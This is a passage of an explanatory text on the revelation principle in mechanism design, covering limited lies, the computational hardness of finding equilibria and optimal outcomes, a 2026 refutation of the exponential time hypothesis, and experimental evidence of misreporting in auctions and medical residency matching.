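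Larson and Sandholm also suggest that the mechanism could advise players when to put off deliberating, or pay whoever can deliberate most easily to do it for everyone.

### Lies that some players can't tell

The proof also assumes that a player can gain nothing by lying to the advocate that they couldn't have gained by lying in the original mechanism. This assumption fails if some lies are impossible. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont modelled such situations in 1986 by listing the types that each type can pass for.

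Suppose a climbing centre wants to admit fifteen- and seventeen-year-olds on their own but not thirteen-year-olds. They all want to get in, and the doorman judges by looks. A thirteen-year-old can pass for fifteen and a fifteen-year-old can pass for seventeen, but a thirteen-year-old can't pass for seventeen.

Under a "fifteen and over" rule, thirteen-year-olds get in by saying they are fifteen. Under a "seventeen and over" rule, fifteen-year-olds get in by saying they are seventeen, but thirteen-year-olds can't pass for seventeen. The stricter rule gives the centre what it wants, but only because fifteen-year-olds lie. A rule under which everyone answers truthfully can't do the same, because it would have to admit anyone who passes for fifteen, including thirteen-year-olds.

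The stricter rule would stop working if advocates were built into it. A fifteen-year-old would tell her advocate her real age, and the advocate would get her in by claiming she was seventeen. But a thirteen-year-old could tell the advocate he was fifteen, and it would get him in with the same claim, which is a bigger lie than he could have told himself.

This can't happen if the possible lies are **transitive**, meaning that if type A can pass for type B, and B can pass for type C, then A can pass for C. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) studies one player whose possible lies are limited. It cites a theorem by Andrew Kephart and Vincent Conitzer that, in this setting, the revelation principle holds if and only if the lies are transitive. Where the principle fails, finding the designer's best mechanism is NP-hard, meaning that no known method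 does it quickly in every large case. The problem is NP-hard even when there are only two outcomes and every type wants the same one, as at the climbing centre.

Kephart and Conitzer also studied lies that are possible but costly. Suppose anyone can look two years older with $10 of make-up and four years older with $50, and getting in is worth $30. Under the stricter rule, fifteen-year-olds pay $10 and get in, while thirteen-year-olds stay away because they would have to spend $50. The principle fails again, because an advocate would let a thirteen-year-old get in with $10 of make-up. If it cost only $20 to look four years older, thirteen-year-olds would get in under the stricter rule too, and the advocate would give them no new opportunity.

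Evidence can make the lies transitive. In the model in *Hotelling Lectures* (2023), players report a type and present evidence, and the designer can often punish anyone who claims a type without showing all the evidence that type would have. Ruth can then pass for Tomas only if she has every document he would show. If Tomas has every document Erika would show, Ruth has those too and could have passed for Erika directly, so an advocate doesn't let her tell any new lies. The climbing centre could get honest answers by asking for birth certificates, but it would have to turn away every fifteen-year-old who had left theirs at home.

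## Can the advocate work out the best play?

Even if Ruth has told her advocate everything and the advocate knows the prior, there is still something to compute. If advocates play an existing game for everybody, as in the proof, someone has to find the equilibrium strategies. If the designer instead collects the reports and chooses an outcome directly, the task is to find the best outcome for those reports. Both tasks are trivial in a second-price auction for one painting, but in larger games either can be too hard for any computer to do.

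### Finding an equilibrium

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium, as long as players may choose their moves at random. His proof gives no quick way to find one. Computer scientists describe the difficulty with a class of problems called PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced.

A maze illustrates the problems in this class. It has 2¹⁰⁰ numbered rooms, each with at most one door in and one door out, and a short program gives the numbers of the next and previous rooms. Room 0 has a way out but no way in. The task is to find another room where a path starts or stops. Such a room must exist, because a walk from room 0 eventually reaches a dead end. It can never return to a room it has already visited, since that room would need a second way in. But at a billion rooms per second, the walk could take 40 trillion years.

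PPAD consists of the problems that a computer can quickly translate into such a maze, and finding a Nash equilibrium is one of them. *Pure-Circuit* (2022) credits Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and Chen, Deng and Teng, with establishing how hard it is. They showed how to turn any such maze into a game whose equilibria reveal a dead end, and Chen and colleagues did so with only two players. Finding an equilibrium is therefore **PPAD-complete**, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found a fast method or proved that none exists.

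These results concern the worst case. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, a computer can quickly find an exact equilibrium by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear inequalities. Small games can also be solved in practice, whatever their payoffs.

### Settling for nearly an equilibrium

An advocate might make do with an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by switching. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, ε might be 0.01. In 2003, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that two players with *n* moves each can come close to an equilibrium by each mixing only about log *n* of their moves, so a computer can try every such mix. The running time grows roughly like *n* to the power log *n*, which is already about 10³⁰ for 1,000 moves. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*,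 proved that for some fixed ε no method does much better, under a hypothesis about how long mazes take to solve.

How hard it is to find an approximate equilibrium depends on how one measures the error. In *On the Complexity of Approximating a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis studied players who will not switch strategies for a gain below a fixed percentage of their current payoff. Finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players, so the method of Lipton and colleagues does not help here.

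With many players, a fixed ε doesn't make the problem easy either. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-person game against each of several neighbours and adds up the payoffs. Approximation in these games is PPAD-complete even if everyone has two moves and three neighbours. *Pure-Circuit* shows that under a stricter kind of approximation, in which players use only moves whose payoff is within ε of the best, the problem is hard for every ε below one third and easy for every ε of one third or more.

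The players in the advocate's problem also have private types. Finding an approximate Bayes-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general for two players who each have only a few moves but many possible types.

### Equilibria in auctions

Auctions have more structure than games in general, and a formula sometimes gives the best bid. In a first-price auction whose bidders all draw their values independently from the same prior, each should bid what they expect the highest rival value to be, given that it is below their own. Ruth's advocate uses this formula to arrive at $40.

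Without that symmetry, the advocate may have no fast way to find the best play. In 2021, Aris Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues studied first-price auctions in which bids come in fixed steps and bidders may disagree about how likely a rival's values are. Finding an approximate equilibrium in these auctions is PPAD-complete, and finding an exact one is at least as hard. Two years later, Xi Chen and Binghui Peng considered bidders who share a prior but may have different ranges of values. If the auctioneer splits ties evenly, there is a fast method for finding an approximate equilibrium for any fixed error ε, although it slows down sharply as ε shrinks. If the auctioneer may use unusual tie-breaking rules, finding an approximate equilibrium is again PPAD-complete.

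The best play is even harder to work out when several auctions run at once. Suppose Ruth wants one dining table and 30 dealers each sell one by second-price auction, all closing at the same moment. If she bids in a few auctions, she may win nothing, and if she bids in many, she may have to pay for several tables. The best set of auctions to enter depends on which prices tend to be low together, and there are more than a billion possible sets.

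Choosing the best set is NP-hard even if the advocate has a complete list of the possible price combinations and their odds. The problem contains the old puzzle of picking, from many groups of three people, some groups that include everyone exactly once. Each person stands for a combination of prices, and each group for a table that is cheap in its members' three combinations. A perfect choice of groups then gets Ruth exactly one cheap table whatever happens. This difficulty arises before anyone looks for an equilibrium, because it concerns only her best reply to bids she can already predict. Yang Cai and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 2014 that finding a Bayes-Nash equilibrium in such auctions can be at least as hard.

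| Game | Exact equilibrium | Approximate equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, one's gain is the other's loss | fast | fast |
| Two players, any payoffs | PPAD-complete | about *n* to the power log *n* |
| Polymatrix, many players | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete for small fixed ε |
| First-price auction, identical priors | formula | formula |
| First-price auction, shared prior, ties split evenly | no fast method known | fast for any fixed ε |
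| First-price auction, bidders disagree about the prior | at least PPAD-hard | PPAD-complete |

### What an approximate advocate does to honesty

If the advocates play only an approximate equilibrium, the proof still works, but it shows only that honesty is optimal to within the same error. Ruth could have gained up to ε by departing from her strategy in the old game, so she may gain up to ε by lying to the advocate. This ε is usually an average over all her possible types, so the error for a particular type can be much larger. An average error of $1 over a hundred equally likely values could be a $100 error at one of them, and Ruth would have a strong reason to lie if she had that value.

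Halpern and Pass give a reason why small errors may not matter. If the designer posts the recommended strategy on a web page for free, and finding a better one takes effort, a player won't look for one to gain a few cents. The argument applies well to built-in advocates, whose strategies players get for free. It is weaker if a firm can find a lie that does better once and sell it to everyone.

Counting effort in the payoffs can also leave a game with no equilibrium. In Halpern and Pass's version of rock-paper-scissors, a win adds 1 to a player's payoff, a loss subtracts 1, and choosing at random subtracts 1 more than always making the same move. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move does at least as well as a random choice and avoids the penalty, so neither player randomises. But if both make fixed moves, at least one of them would do better by switching to the move that beats the other's.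 An advocate asked for the equilibrium strategy would have nothing to return. Halpern and Pass show that an equilibrium exists again under natural conditions, such as when randomising carries no penalty.

A designer can sometimes avoid searching for an equilibrium. If a mediator may give each player a private recommendation, as the arbitrator did in rock-paper-scissors, the conditions for everybody to obey are linear inequalities, and linear programming finds the best recommendations. The conditions for honesty in a direct mechanism are also linear, so a designer can search the truthful mechanisms without solving another game first. But the linear programme has to cover every combination of reports. If values are in whole dollars up to 100, there are 10,000 combinations for Ruth and Tomas and 10²⁰ for ten bidders.

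### Finding the best outcome

If the designer wants the outcome with the highest total value, the **Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism** works without any prior. Players report their values, and the mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest reported total and charges each player the loss they impose on the others.

Suppose a desk and a chair are for sale. Erika would pay $10 for the two together and nothing for either alone. Ruth wants only the chair and would pay $8 for it. Tomas wants only the desk and would also pay $8. The total value is highest, at $16, when Ruth gets the chair and Tomas gets the desk. Without Ruth, the highest total value for the others would be $10, with both items going to Erika. With Ruth, the others get $8 in value, all of it Tomas's. Ruth pays the $2 difference, and Tomas pays $2 by the same calculation.

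Honesty is a dominant strategy because of how the payment is built. Ruth's gain is

(her true value for the outcome + the others' reported values for it) − (the others' best total without her).

Her report doesn't change the last part of her payoff, so she wants the outcome that makes the first part as large as possible. The mechanism chooses that outcome if she reports honestly. The second-price auction is this mechanism with a single object.

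The argument depends on the mechanism finding the true maximum, which is NP-hard with many objects, even if every bidder wants just one bundle. Software solves many real cases exactly, but a designer who needs an answer in a limited time may use a rule of thumb.

### A greedy rule

Suppose a rule accepts the highest bid first and then whatever still fits. Erika's $10 bid wins her the desk and the chair, and Ruth and Tomas get nothing. Suppose also that the designer keeps the VCG payment formula and applies it to this rule's results.

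Ruth gains nothing by telling the truth. If she bids $11 for the chair, the rule serves her first, Erika's bid no longer fits, and Tomas gets the desk. The others would have had $10 of value without Ruth and now have $8, so she pays $2 for a chair worth $8 to her and gains $6. Her lie also corrects the rule's mistake, raising the total value from $10 to $16.

But the lie is risky. If the desk were worth only $1 to Tomas, the same bid would win her the chair for $9, and she would lose $1. So Ruth's advocate again needs to know what the others will bid, even though the mechanism's main attraction was that nobody needed to know this.

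Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, prove that nearly every shortcut has this fault. They call a rule reasonable if an object that only one bidder wants always goes to that bidder. With VCG payments, no reasonable rule for auctions of several objects is truthful unless it finds the exact optimum. To keep the auction truthful, the designer can only limit the possible outcomes in advance and then find the exact best among those. Selling everything as one lot, for example, is truthful, but if Ruth wanted only the chair, at $9, Tomas wanted only the desk, at $8, and Erika stayed at home, Ruth would get both and the desk would be wasted. For problems such as buying the cheapest route through a network from the owners of its links, they show that any truthful shortcut with VCG payments sometimes gives results arbitrarily far from the best.

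Different payments can make honesty dominant again under the greedy rule if each bidder wants one particular bundle. Daniel Lehmann, Liadan O'Callaghan and Yoav Shoham showed in 2002 that the designer can do this by charging winners the lowest bid with which they would still have won. Erika then pays $8. Ruth has no reason to exaggerate, because she would have to pay $10 to displace Erika. The total stays at $10, however. No equally general method is available for bidders who want many different bundles.

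To keep players from working out which lie to tell, researchers have designed mechanisms in which finding a profitable lie is NP-hard. But Nisan and Ronen point out that such lies are only hard to find in the worst case, and may be easy to find in typical ones.

### A second chance

Nisan and Ronen instead let players improve the result openly. In their **second-chance mechanism**, each player reports a type and may also submit an appeal, a small program that takes everybody's reports and returns different figures to feed to the rule. The mechanism runs the rule on the original reports and on each appeal's figures. It then compares the results using the original reports and keeps the one with the highest total value. Payments follow the VCG formula.

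Ruth now reports $8 honestly and submits an appeal that raises her bid to $11. The greedy rule gives a total of $10 on the real reports and $16 on the figures in her appeal. The mechanism keeps the second result, so she pays $2 and gains $6, as she did by lying. If the desk is worth only $1 to Tomas, her appeal leads to a total of $9, so the mechanism ignores it and she loses nothing. Testing a lie through an appeal always leaves Ruth at least as well off as telling it.

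Nisan and Ronen call this property feasible truthfulness. A player who reports her true type and puts every trick she knows into her appeal knows of no situation in which lying would have served her better. If everyone is honest, the total is at least as high as the rule would have reached without the appeals.

This is a weaker guarantee than a dominant strategy gives. Ruth might do better with a lie she hasn't thought of, and she may regret her honesty once someone explains that lie to her. The guarantee also covers only what she knows about the others' reports, not their appeals. Tomas's appeal takes her report as an input, so if she knew how it worked, she might lie to steer it towards a better suggestion. The outcome may also be far from the best possible, since the appeals may all be poor. Somebody also has to write the appeals, and the designer has to limit how long they may run. In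 effect, each player brings a private advocate, who may propose anything but can't misstate what the player wants.

### Hardness after October 2026

Some claims about how hard these problems are relied on the **exponential time hypothesis (ETH)**, which is now known to be false. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* true-or-false variables to meet a list of conditions, each of which can be met in any of three ways. Checking every setting takes 2*ⁿ* steps, and under ETH every method needs at least 2*ᶜⁿ* steps for some fixed *c* above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that breaks this limit, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another, which a Claude model had found. Both came with computer-checked proofs. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation.

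The new algorithms are still slow. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that OpenAI's takes time of about 2 to the power *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*). The saving in the exponent is less than one factor of log *n*. Fortnow also points out that results derived from the hypothesis could still be true, though they no longer have a proof.

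One such result concerns finding an approximate equilibrium that is also good for the players as a group, as an advocate would like to do. In *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium*, Braverman, Ko and Weinstein proved that doing this substantially faster than *k* to the power log *k*, for a game with *k* moves, would refute ETH. Since ETH is false, the theorem no longer rules anything out, but most of it would still hold under a weaker assumption. Their method turns a 3-SAT problem with *n* variables into a game with about 2 to the power √*n* moves, so a fast way to find good approximate equilibria would solve 3-SAT in roughly that time. For 10,000 variables the exponent would be in the hundreds or low thousands, depending on the details. The exponent of the October algorithm grows far faster than √*n*.

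Rubinstein's limit for approximate two-player equilibria rests on a different hypothesis, ETH for PPAD, under which solving a maze whose room numbers have *n* digits takes about 2*ⁿ* steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The October algorithm saves less than one logarithmic factor there, so it would not contradict this hypothesis even if it carried over to mazes without loss. A 3-SAT algorithm that saved a power of *n* in the exponent could contradict it if it carried over. The limit therefore stands, but its assumption looks less safe than it did, since ETH itself had seemed safe for 27 years.

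Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015), in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, had earlier reached the same limit by assuming a conjecture known as PCP for PPAD. The conjecture is, roughly, that it remains PPAD-hard to find strategies that leave all but a few players with little reason to switch. Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles*, use it to show that it can be PPAD-hard to find market prices at which every buyer gets nearly the best bundle their budget allows. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD" among the October results from OpenAI's model. If that theorem covers the conjecture in the form Deligkas and colleagues use, their result no longer has to assume it.

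The PPAD-completeness results for exact equilibria, polymatrix games and first-price auctions show that these problems are as hard as the maze, and they don't rely on ETH. Part of the evidence that the maze is hard comes from cryptography. *Finding a Nash Equilibrium Is No Easier Than Breaking Fiat-Shamir* (Li and Gupta, 2024) presents a result by Arka Rai Choudhuri and colleagues. They show that PPAD contains hard problems if there is no fast way to count the solutions of problems like 3-SAT, and if a standard technique for turning a question-and-answer proof into a single message is secure in one particular use. OpenAI's algorithm counts solutions, but far too slowly to affect this result. Older arguments relied on a way of scrambling programs that Li and Gupta consider speculative, because attackers have broken many of the proposed versions.

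Ruth's 30 tables and the VCG mechanism's search for the best division are hard only if P differs from NP, that is, if some problems whose answers are quick to check have no quick solution. That question was still open at the end of November 2026 (The News International, *AI and P vs NP problem*, 2026). According to Fortnow, OpenAI's new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, the core of the haulage firms' route planning, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. It doesn't make 3-SAT easier in practice either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

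## What happens when the players reason imperfectly?

The revelation principle assumes that players could have found the equilibrium themselves and that, once they have advocates, they can see that honesty is best. People who simplify, misjudge probabilities or misunderstand the rules may be unable to do either.

### An advocate that copies mistakes

In 1993 Hammond extended the principle to players who each build a simplified picture of the game and choose the best move within it. They may leave out some of the other players, outcomes or their own options. Hammond takes these pictures as given, as economists usually do with tastes, and leaves it to psychologists to explain them.

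The revelation principle still holds if a player's type includes her beliefs about how the others will play. Suppose Ruth, bidding in the first-price auction, is convinced that Tomas will bid exactly $45. She bids $46 and expects to gain $34. A built-in advocate can ask what the painting is worth to her and what she expects Tomas to do, and then bid $46 for her. No other report looks better to her, so she answers honestly.

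But the advocate has repeated Ruth's mistake. Tomas really bids half his value, so his bid is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $50. A bid of $46 wins 92% of the time and earns Ruth $31.28 on average, whereas a bid of $40 would earn her $32.

A better advocate would ignore Ruth's opinion of Tomas and bid $40, but that could change who gets the painting. If the painting is worth $85 to Tomas, he bids $42.50, which loses to $46 but beats $40. Ruth also has a reason to lie to the better advocate. She thinks $40 is sure to lose, so if she knows that the advocate bids half the value she reports, she will report $92 so that it bids $46.

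The theorem covers only an advocate that plays as its client would have played, which is a problem for anyone who wants an advocate because it plays better than they do. Ruth might trust the better advocate's judgement over her own and tell it the truth, but she would then have given up the belief that produced her strategy, and the outcome of the old game would no longer be the one to copy.

Hammond concludes that the principle is "significantly weakened". The equivalent direct mechanism now depends on how the players picture the game and which strategies the designer believes they will choose. Ruth may not even be able to describe her picture. Hammond sees only two options. Economists can accept that outcomes depend on how people think about the game, or they can stick to dominant strategies, where it doesn't matter what Ruth thinks of Tomas. He believes economists have neglected dominant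 strategies for too long.

### Options that nobody chooses

A direct mechanism cannot copy some mistakes. Suppose a restaurant sells wine at $20, $30 and $60 a bottle. Thrifty diners order the $20 bottle. Cautious diners want something better but never order the most expensive wine on the list, so they take the $30 bottle, and nobody orders the $60 bottle.

In the direct version, the waiter asks diners whether they are thrifty or cautious, then brings the thrifty ones the $20 bottle and the cautious ones the $30 bottle. This removes the $60 bottle, which nobody drank, and makes the $30 bottle the most expensive one available, so the cautious diners say they are thrifty to get the $20 bottle.

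Rubbini (2024), in *The Revelation Principle without Rational Expectations*, gives three conditions that together are enough for the principle to hold, whatever theory describes how people play:

- Renaming the moves makes no difference to what people do.
- If a player gets a second copy of some move, the old pattern of play can continue.
- If the designer removes moves that nobody makes, the old pattern of play can continue.

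The proof builds the direct mechanism by removing the moves that nobody makes, copying any move that several types share so that each type has its own, and then renaming each move after the type that makes it.

The diners break the third condition, but several theories of imperfect reasoning satisfy all three. One is **cursed equilibrium**, in which players know how often others make each move but underestimate how much those moves depend on private information. Someone bidding for a jar of coins might know roughly how others bid, but forget that a rival who bids low made a low estimate.

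In **level-k** theories, level-0 players do something simple, such as choosing at random, and players at each higher level make the best reply to the level just below. These theories meet the conditions if the designer can choose what level-0 players do. If level-0 behaviour is fixed and no player is actually at level 0, the conditions can fail, because the direct mechanism may remove the moves that level-1 players think they are responding to.

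The principle also fails for **rationalisability**, which lets players hold any belief about the others that is consistent with everyone being rational. In Rubbini's counterexample, Ruth chooses Up or Down, and Tomas, who doesn't care what happens, chooses Left, Middle or Right.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | film | nothing | nothing |
| Down | nothing | dinner | dinner |

Dinner is worth 1 to Ruth, and the film is worth 1 if she likes films and −1 if she doesn't. If she doesn't, Down is always better. If she does, she may choose Up because she expects Tomas to choose Left. Tomas never chooses Left, so Ruth gets nothing if she likes films and dinner if she doesn't. Suppose a direct mechanism asks her whether she likes films and follows the same plan. She will always say that she dislikes them, because that answer gets her dinner and the other gets her nothing.

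Rubbini also separates the claim that a direct mechanism can do whatever any mechanism can from the claim that honesty in that mechanism must be best for players with correct beliefs. The ordinary principle combines the two. The first claim is true for cursed players, but honesty need only look best under their mistaken beliefs. The second claim holds if players can foresee which outcome the designer is aiming for. The $42.19 limit on what Jack and Jill can gain from painting their room relies on the second claim.

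### Players who distort probabilities

People often treat a 1% chance as if it were larger and a 99% chance as if it were smaller. A leading model of this is **cumulative prospect theory**, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (Phade and Anantharam, 2021) shows that the revelation principle fails for players who fit this model.

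In their example, a designer makes one choice for two players, between a safe option and two gambles. Each player may be eager for the safe option, dread it, or have mild feelings about all three options. The designer wants to choose the safe option if either player is eager for it, and otherwise to toss a coin between the gambles. For a mild player, the safe option is worth 5.816, gamble A gives 13.616 or nothing with even odds, and gamble B gives 8.616 or 3.8 with even odds.

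If the designer asks the players for their types and tosses the coin afterwards, a mild player does better by claiming to be eager. The designer can instead let mild players toss their own coins in private and report "mild, A" or "mild, B", which makes the gamble they name more likely to be chosen. This carries out the same plan, but mild players now report their type honestly.

| What a mild player does | 13.616 | 8.616 | 5.816 | 3.8 | 0 | Worth to the player |
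|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports "mild", designer tosses the coin | 22% | 22% | 12.5% | 22% | 22% | 5.699 |
| Reports "mild, A" after own coin toss | 37.5% | 6.25% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 37.5% | 5.824 |
| Reports "mild, B" after own coin toss | 6.25% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 6.25% | 5.824 |
| Claims to be eager | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5.816 |

The first row is the average of the next two, yet the player values it less than either of them. That can't happen to someone who weighs outcomes by their true probabilities, who would value the first row at about 6.42 and report honestly. Even if the designer changes how the plan treats two mild players, any direct mechanism that keeps the rest of the plan makes honesty worth at most 5.7993, which is still less than the safe option.

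The designer can fix this by tossing the coins and telling each player one result before asking for a type. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium again, and Phade and Anantharam prove a version of the principle for mechanisms that include such private messages. So an advocate for these players has to tell them something before they report.

Dominant strategies protect these players less than they protect others. In another of the paper's examples, a player can report honestly and get a gamble worth 2 whatever the other player reports, or lie and get 1.99 for certain. If the player thinks the other's two possible reports are equally likely, honesty leads to a mixture of two gambles. The player values this mixture at only 1.985 and so prefers to lie.

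### Gaining from failed lies

The proof that truthful mechanisms can do as well as any others also assumes that every player finds the best lie in the original mechanism. Conitzer and Sandholm built a case in which a designer does better with an untruthful mechanism because the best lie is hard to find.

Othman and Sandholm use simple numbers to retell the example of a firm that has to put together a team of a fixed size. The personnel director gains 2 if some members of the team are friends. A manager with no particular team in mind gains 1 if none of the members are friends. Other managers want one specific team and gain an extra 3 if they get it.

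In the best truthful mechanism, a manager with no specific team in mind gets a team without friends, for a total gain of 1. The firm would prefer to give this manager a team with friends, for a total gain of 2, but then the manager would claim to want a specific team without friends. The firm has to honour such requests because the sincere ones are worth so much.

The untruthful mechanism gives the manager a team with friends anyway. The manager can still lie, but only by naming a team without friends. Finding one is NP-hard, and with 100 employees and a team of ten there are about 17 trillion possible teams. If the manager finds one, the total is 1, the same as in the best truthful mechanism. If not, the total is 2. Conitzer (2006) adds in *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation* that under the untruthful mechanism the firm doesn't have to search for a team without friends. He considers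 the revelation principle correct but inapplicable here, because one of its conditions fails.

The gain lasts only as long as the manager lacks a good private advocate. For a staff of 100, ordinary optimisation software would usually find a team in which no two members are friends, if one existed. The manager would then be better off by 1 and the personnel director worse off by 2.

Othman and Sandholm then asked how often designers can profit like this. They looked for mechanisms that match the best truthful one if everyone lies perfectly and do strictly better whenever anyone fails to. They proved that no such mechanism exists if any player has two types with different best lies that lead to different outcomes.

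To prove this, suppose the designer wants to maximise Ruth's gain plus everything else the designer cares about. Ruth's best lie is X if she is one type and Y if she is another. If the first type says Y by mistake, she gains no more than she would have from X, so the total can rise only if everything else is better under Y. If the second type says X by mistake, the total can rise only if everything else is better under X. These conditions contradict each other, so the two mistakes cannot both raise the total.

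Such mechanisms can exist when each player has at most one type that gains by lying. In one of Othman and Sandholm's examples, two players each do best by lying. They gain 2 in total if both lie, and 3 or 4 if one or both forget to. But in most games many types can gain by lying. In Jack and Jill's bidding game, for example, honest bids raised their joint gain, but timid ones left the room unpainted. Othman and Sandholm also warn that people who can't find the best lie won't necessarily tell the truth. They may guess at a good lie or submit anything at all.

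### Sealed bids and rising prices

Researchers use second-price auctions to test whether people are honest when honesty is a dominant strategy. They tell each participant what an item is worth to them and pay the winner the difference between that value and the price, so they can easily see who bids a different amount. In 1987, John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin reported that prices in these auctions averaged about 11% above what honest bidding would have produced. In rising-price auctions with the same values, participants soon learned to drop out when the price reached their value.

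Overbidding by a tenth is hard to unlearn because it rarely hurts. If Ruth bids $88 instead of $80 against an honest Tomas, the result changes only when his value is between $80 and $88. That happens 8% of the time and costs her $4 on average when it does. So the mistake lowers her average gain of $32 per auction by 32 cents.

Shengwu Li's 2017 notion of an obviously dominant strategy explains why the rising-price auction is easier. In a sealed auction, the worst that can happen if Ruth bids $80 is that she gains nothing. The best that can happen if she bids $90 is that Tomas bids nothing and she gains $80. She can't conclude from these two outcomes that she should bid $80. She has to check each bid Tomas could make and see that $80 does at least as well against it.

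In a rising-price auction, a bidder who values the item at $80 only needs to look at the current price. At $60, dropping out gets her nothing, while staying in until $80 can't leave her worse off. At $81, staying in can't gain her anything and could lose her money.

Li tested this in the laboratory with auctions and with a game in which four people choose prizes in a random order. When participants submitted ranked lists and a computer chose for them, about a third of the games ended differently than they would have with honest lists. When participants took turns choosing, fewer than one in ten did. Honesty was a dominant strategy in both versions.

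When players reason imperfectly, built-in advocates are a problem because they turn a rising-price auction into a second-price sealed-bid one, where people make more mistakes. Bidding as the price rises makes the right choice easy to see, but the advocate now does that bidding for the players.

The reason for the difference is still in dispute. Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch repeated Li's auctions and added some intermediate versions. Participants did better if they submitted a sealed bid and then watched a rising price, and better again if they could see others drop out. Letting them bid during the rise, the step that makes honesty obviously dominant, had no significant effect of its own. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) argues that comparing the worst case with the best may not be the only shortcut, and that the order of the possible strategies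 can also help. In the sealed auction, Ruth could consider raising a bid of $70 by a dollar. The extra dollar matters only if Tomas's bid lies between the two bids, and then it wins her a painting for less than it is worth to her. The same goes for every further dollar until she reaches $80.

### Ranking hospitals

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from matching. In the United States, graduating medical students rank the hospitals that interviewed them, the hospitals rank the students, and a computer assigns the posts using a version of **deferred acceptance**. Each student applies to the first hospital on their list. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to its number of posts, and rejects the rest, who apply to the next hospital on their lists. A hospital may later drop a student for an applicant it prefers. The process ends when every student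 either has a post or has run out of hospitals to apply to.

A student therefore loses nothing by ranking a long shot first. If it turns them down, their second choice still considers them on equal terms with everyone who applied earlier. Without couples and other complications, honest ranking is a dominant strategy for students. The real system has such complications, but in simulations of five years' matches, at most nine students a year out of 20,000 to 25,000 could have gained by misreporting.

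Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed students at 23 medical schools in 2012, after they had submitted their lists but before they knew the results. Of the 561 students whose answers he analysed, 17% said their list did not give their true order of preference. These included 5% who said they had chosen it strategically, 11% who gave another reason, often a partner or a location, and two people who said they had made a mistake. The 11% may have been honest in the economist's sense, since wanting to live near a partner is also a preference.

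The 5% is more informative because these students are highly educated, care a great deal about the result, and are told by the organisers on their website that honesty is best. Strategic lists were more common among men (7%, against 4% of women), students with weaker grades and those applying to competitive specialities. Advice from friends may not help. In an experiment by Tingting Ding and Andrew Schotter, cited by Rees-Jones, advice passed from one generation of participants to the next made them less honest over time.

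Other measures of misreporting are higher. In an online experiment just after a later match, 1,714 medical students did a similar ranking task for money, and 23% misreported. Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2020), in *Misunderstanding the Match*, surveyed third-year students at one medical school in the American Midwest. Of the 140 who answered, 63% said their perceived competitiveness would have at least a moderate influence on their list. It should have no influence unless they want to work somewhere that suits their level.

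### Turning down free money

Surveys rely on people's own account of their preferences. In *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer avoid this problem by studying applications to Israeli graduate programmes in psychology, which had switched to deferred acceptance. Some programmes offered places both with and without funding, and applicants ranked the two separately. The funded place was the same place with money added, so nobody should have ranked it lower or left it out. About one in five of the applicants who could make this mistake did so.

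Even that is a minimum, because the lists don't show whether an applicant put a second-favourite programme first. Surveys of Israeli applicants suggested that other misreports were common. Fewer people admitted to the funding mistake than had made it, so the American 5% may well be too low.

Ran Shorrer and Sándor Sóvágó found the same mistake in Hungary, where university applicants can rank a course both with and without a tuition waiver worth thousands of dollars. In 2013, at least 10% of applicants gave up a chance of a waiver and gained nothing in return.

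### Explaining the rules

If people misreport because they don't understand the rules, better explanations should help. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* with 287 Cornell University students and 255 members of the public who took part online. Each participant received one of five descriptions of the procedure, none of which advised them how to rank prizes. Each then competed with three computerised players for four prizes over ten rounds.

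One description taught the steps of deferred acceptance. Another gave a simplified textbook definition of a mechanism in which honesty is dominant. A third, the "menu" description, told participants that the other players' rankings determine which prizes are available to them (their menu), and that they receive the available prize they ranked highest. It follows directly that honesty is best, because their own ranking can't change the menu. A fourth combined the menu description with full instructions for working out the menu, and the fifth gave almost no information.

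| Description | Average score on why honesty is best | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
| Steps of deferred acceptance | 56% | 56% |
| Menu, with full instructions | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook definition | 62% | 53% |
| Menu only | 71% | 59% |

Most people could learn the procedure, and 76% of those who learned its steps correctly worked out their own result in a test case at the first attempt. But learning the steps taught them almost nothing about why they should be honest. The short menu description taught this much better, though it had only a small effect on what people did.

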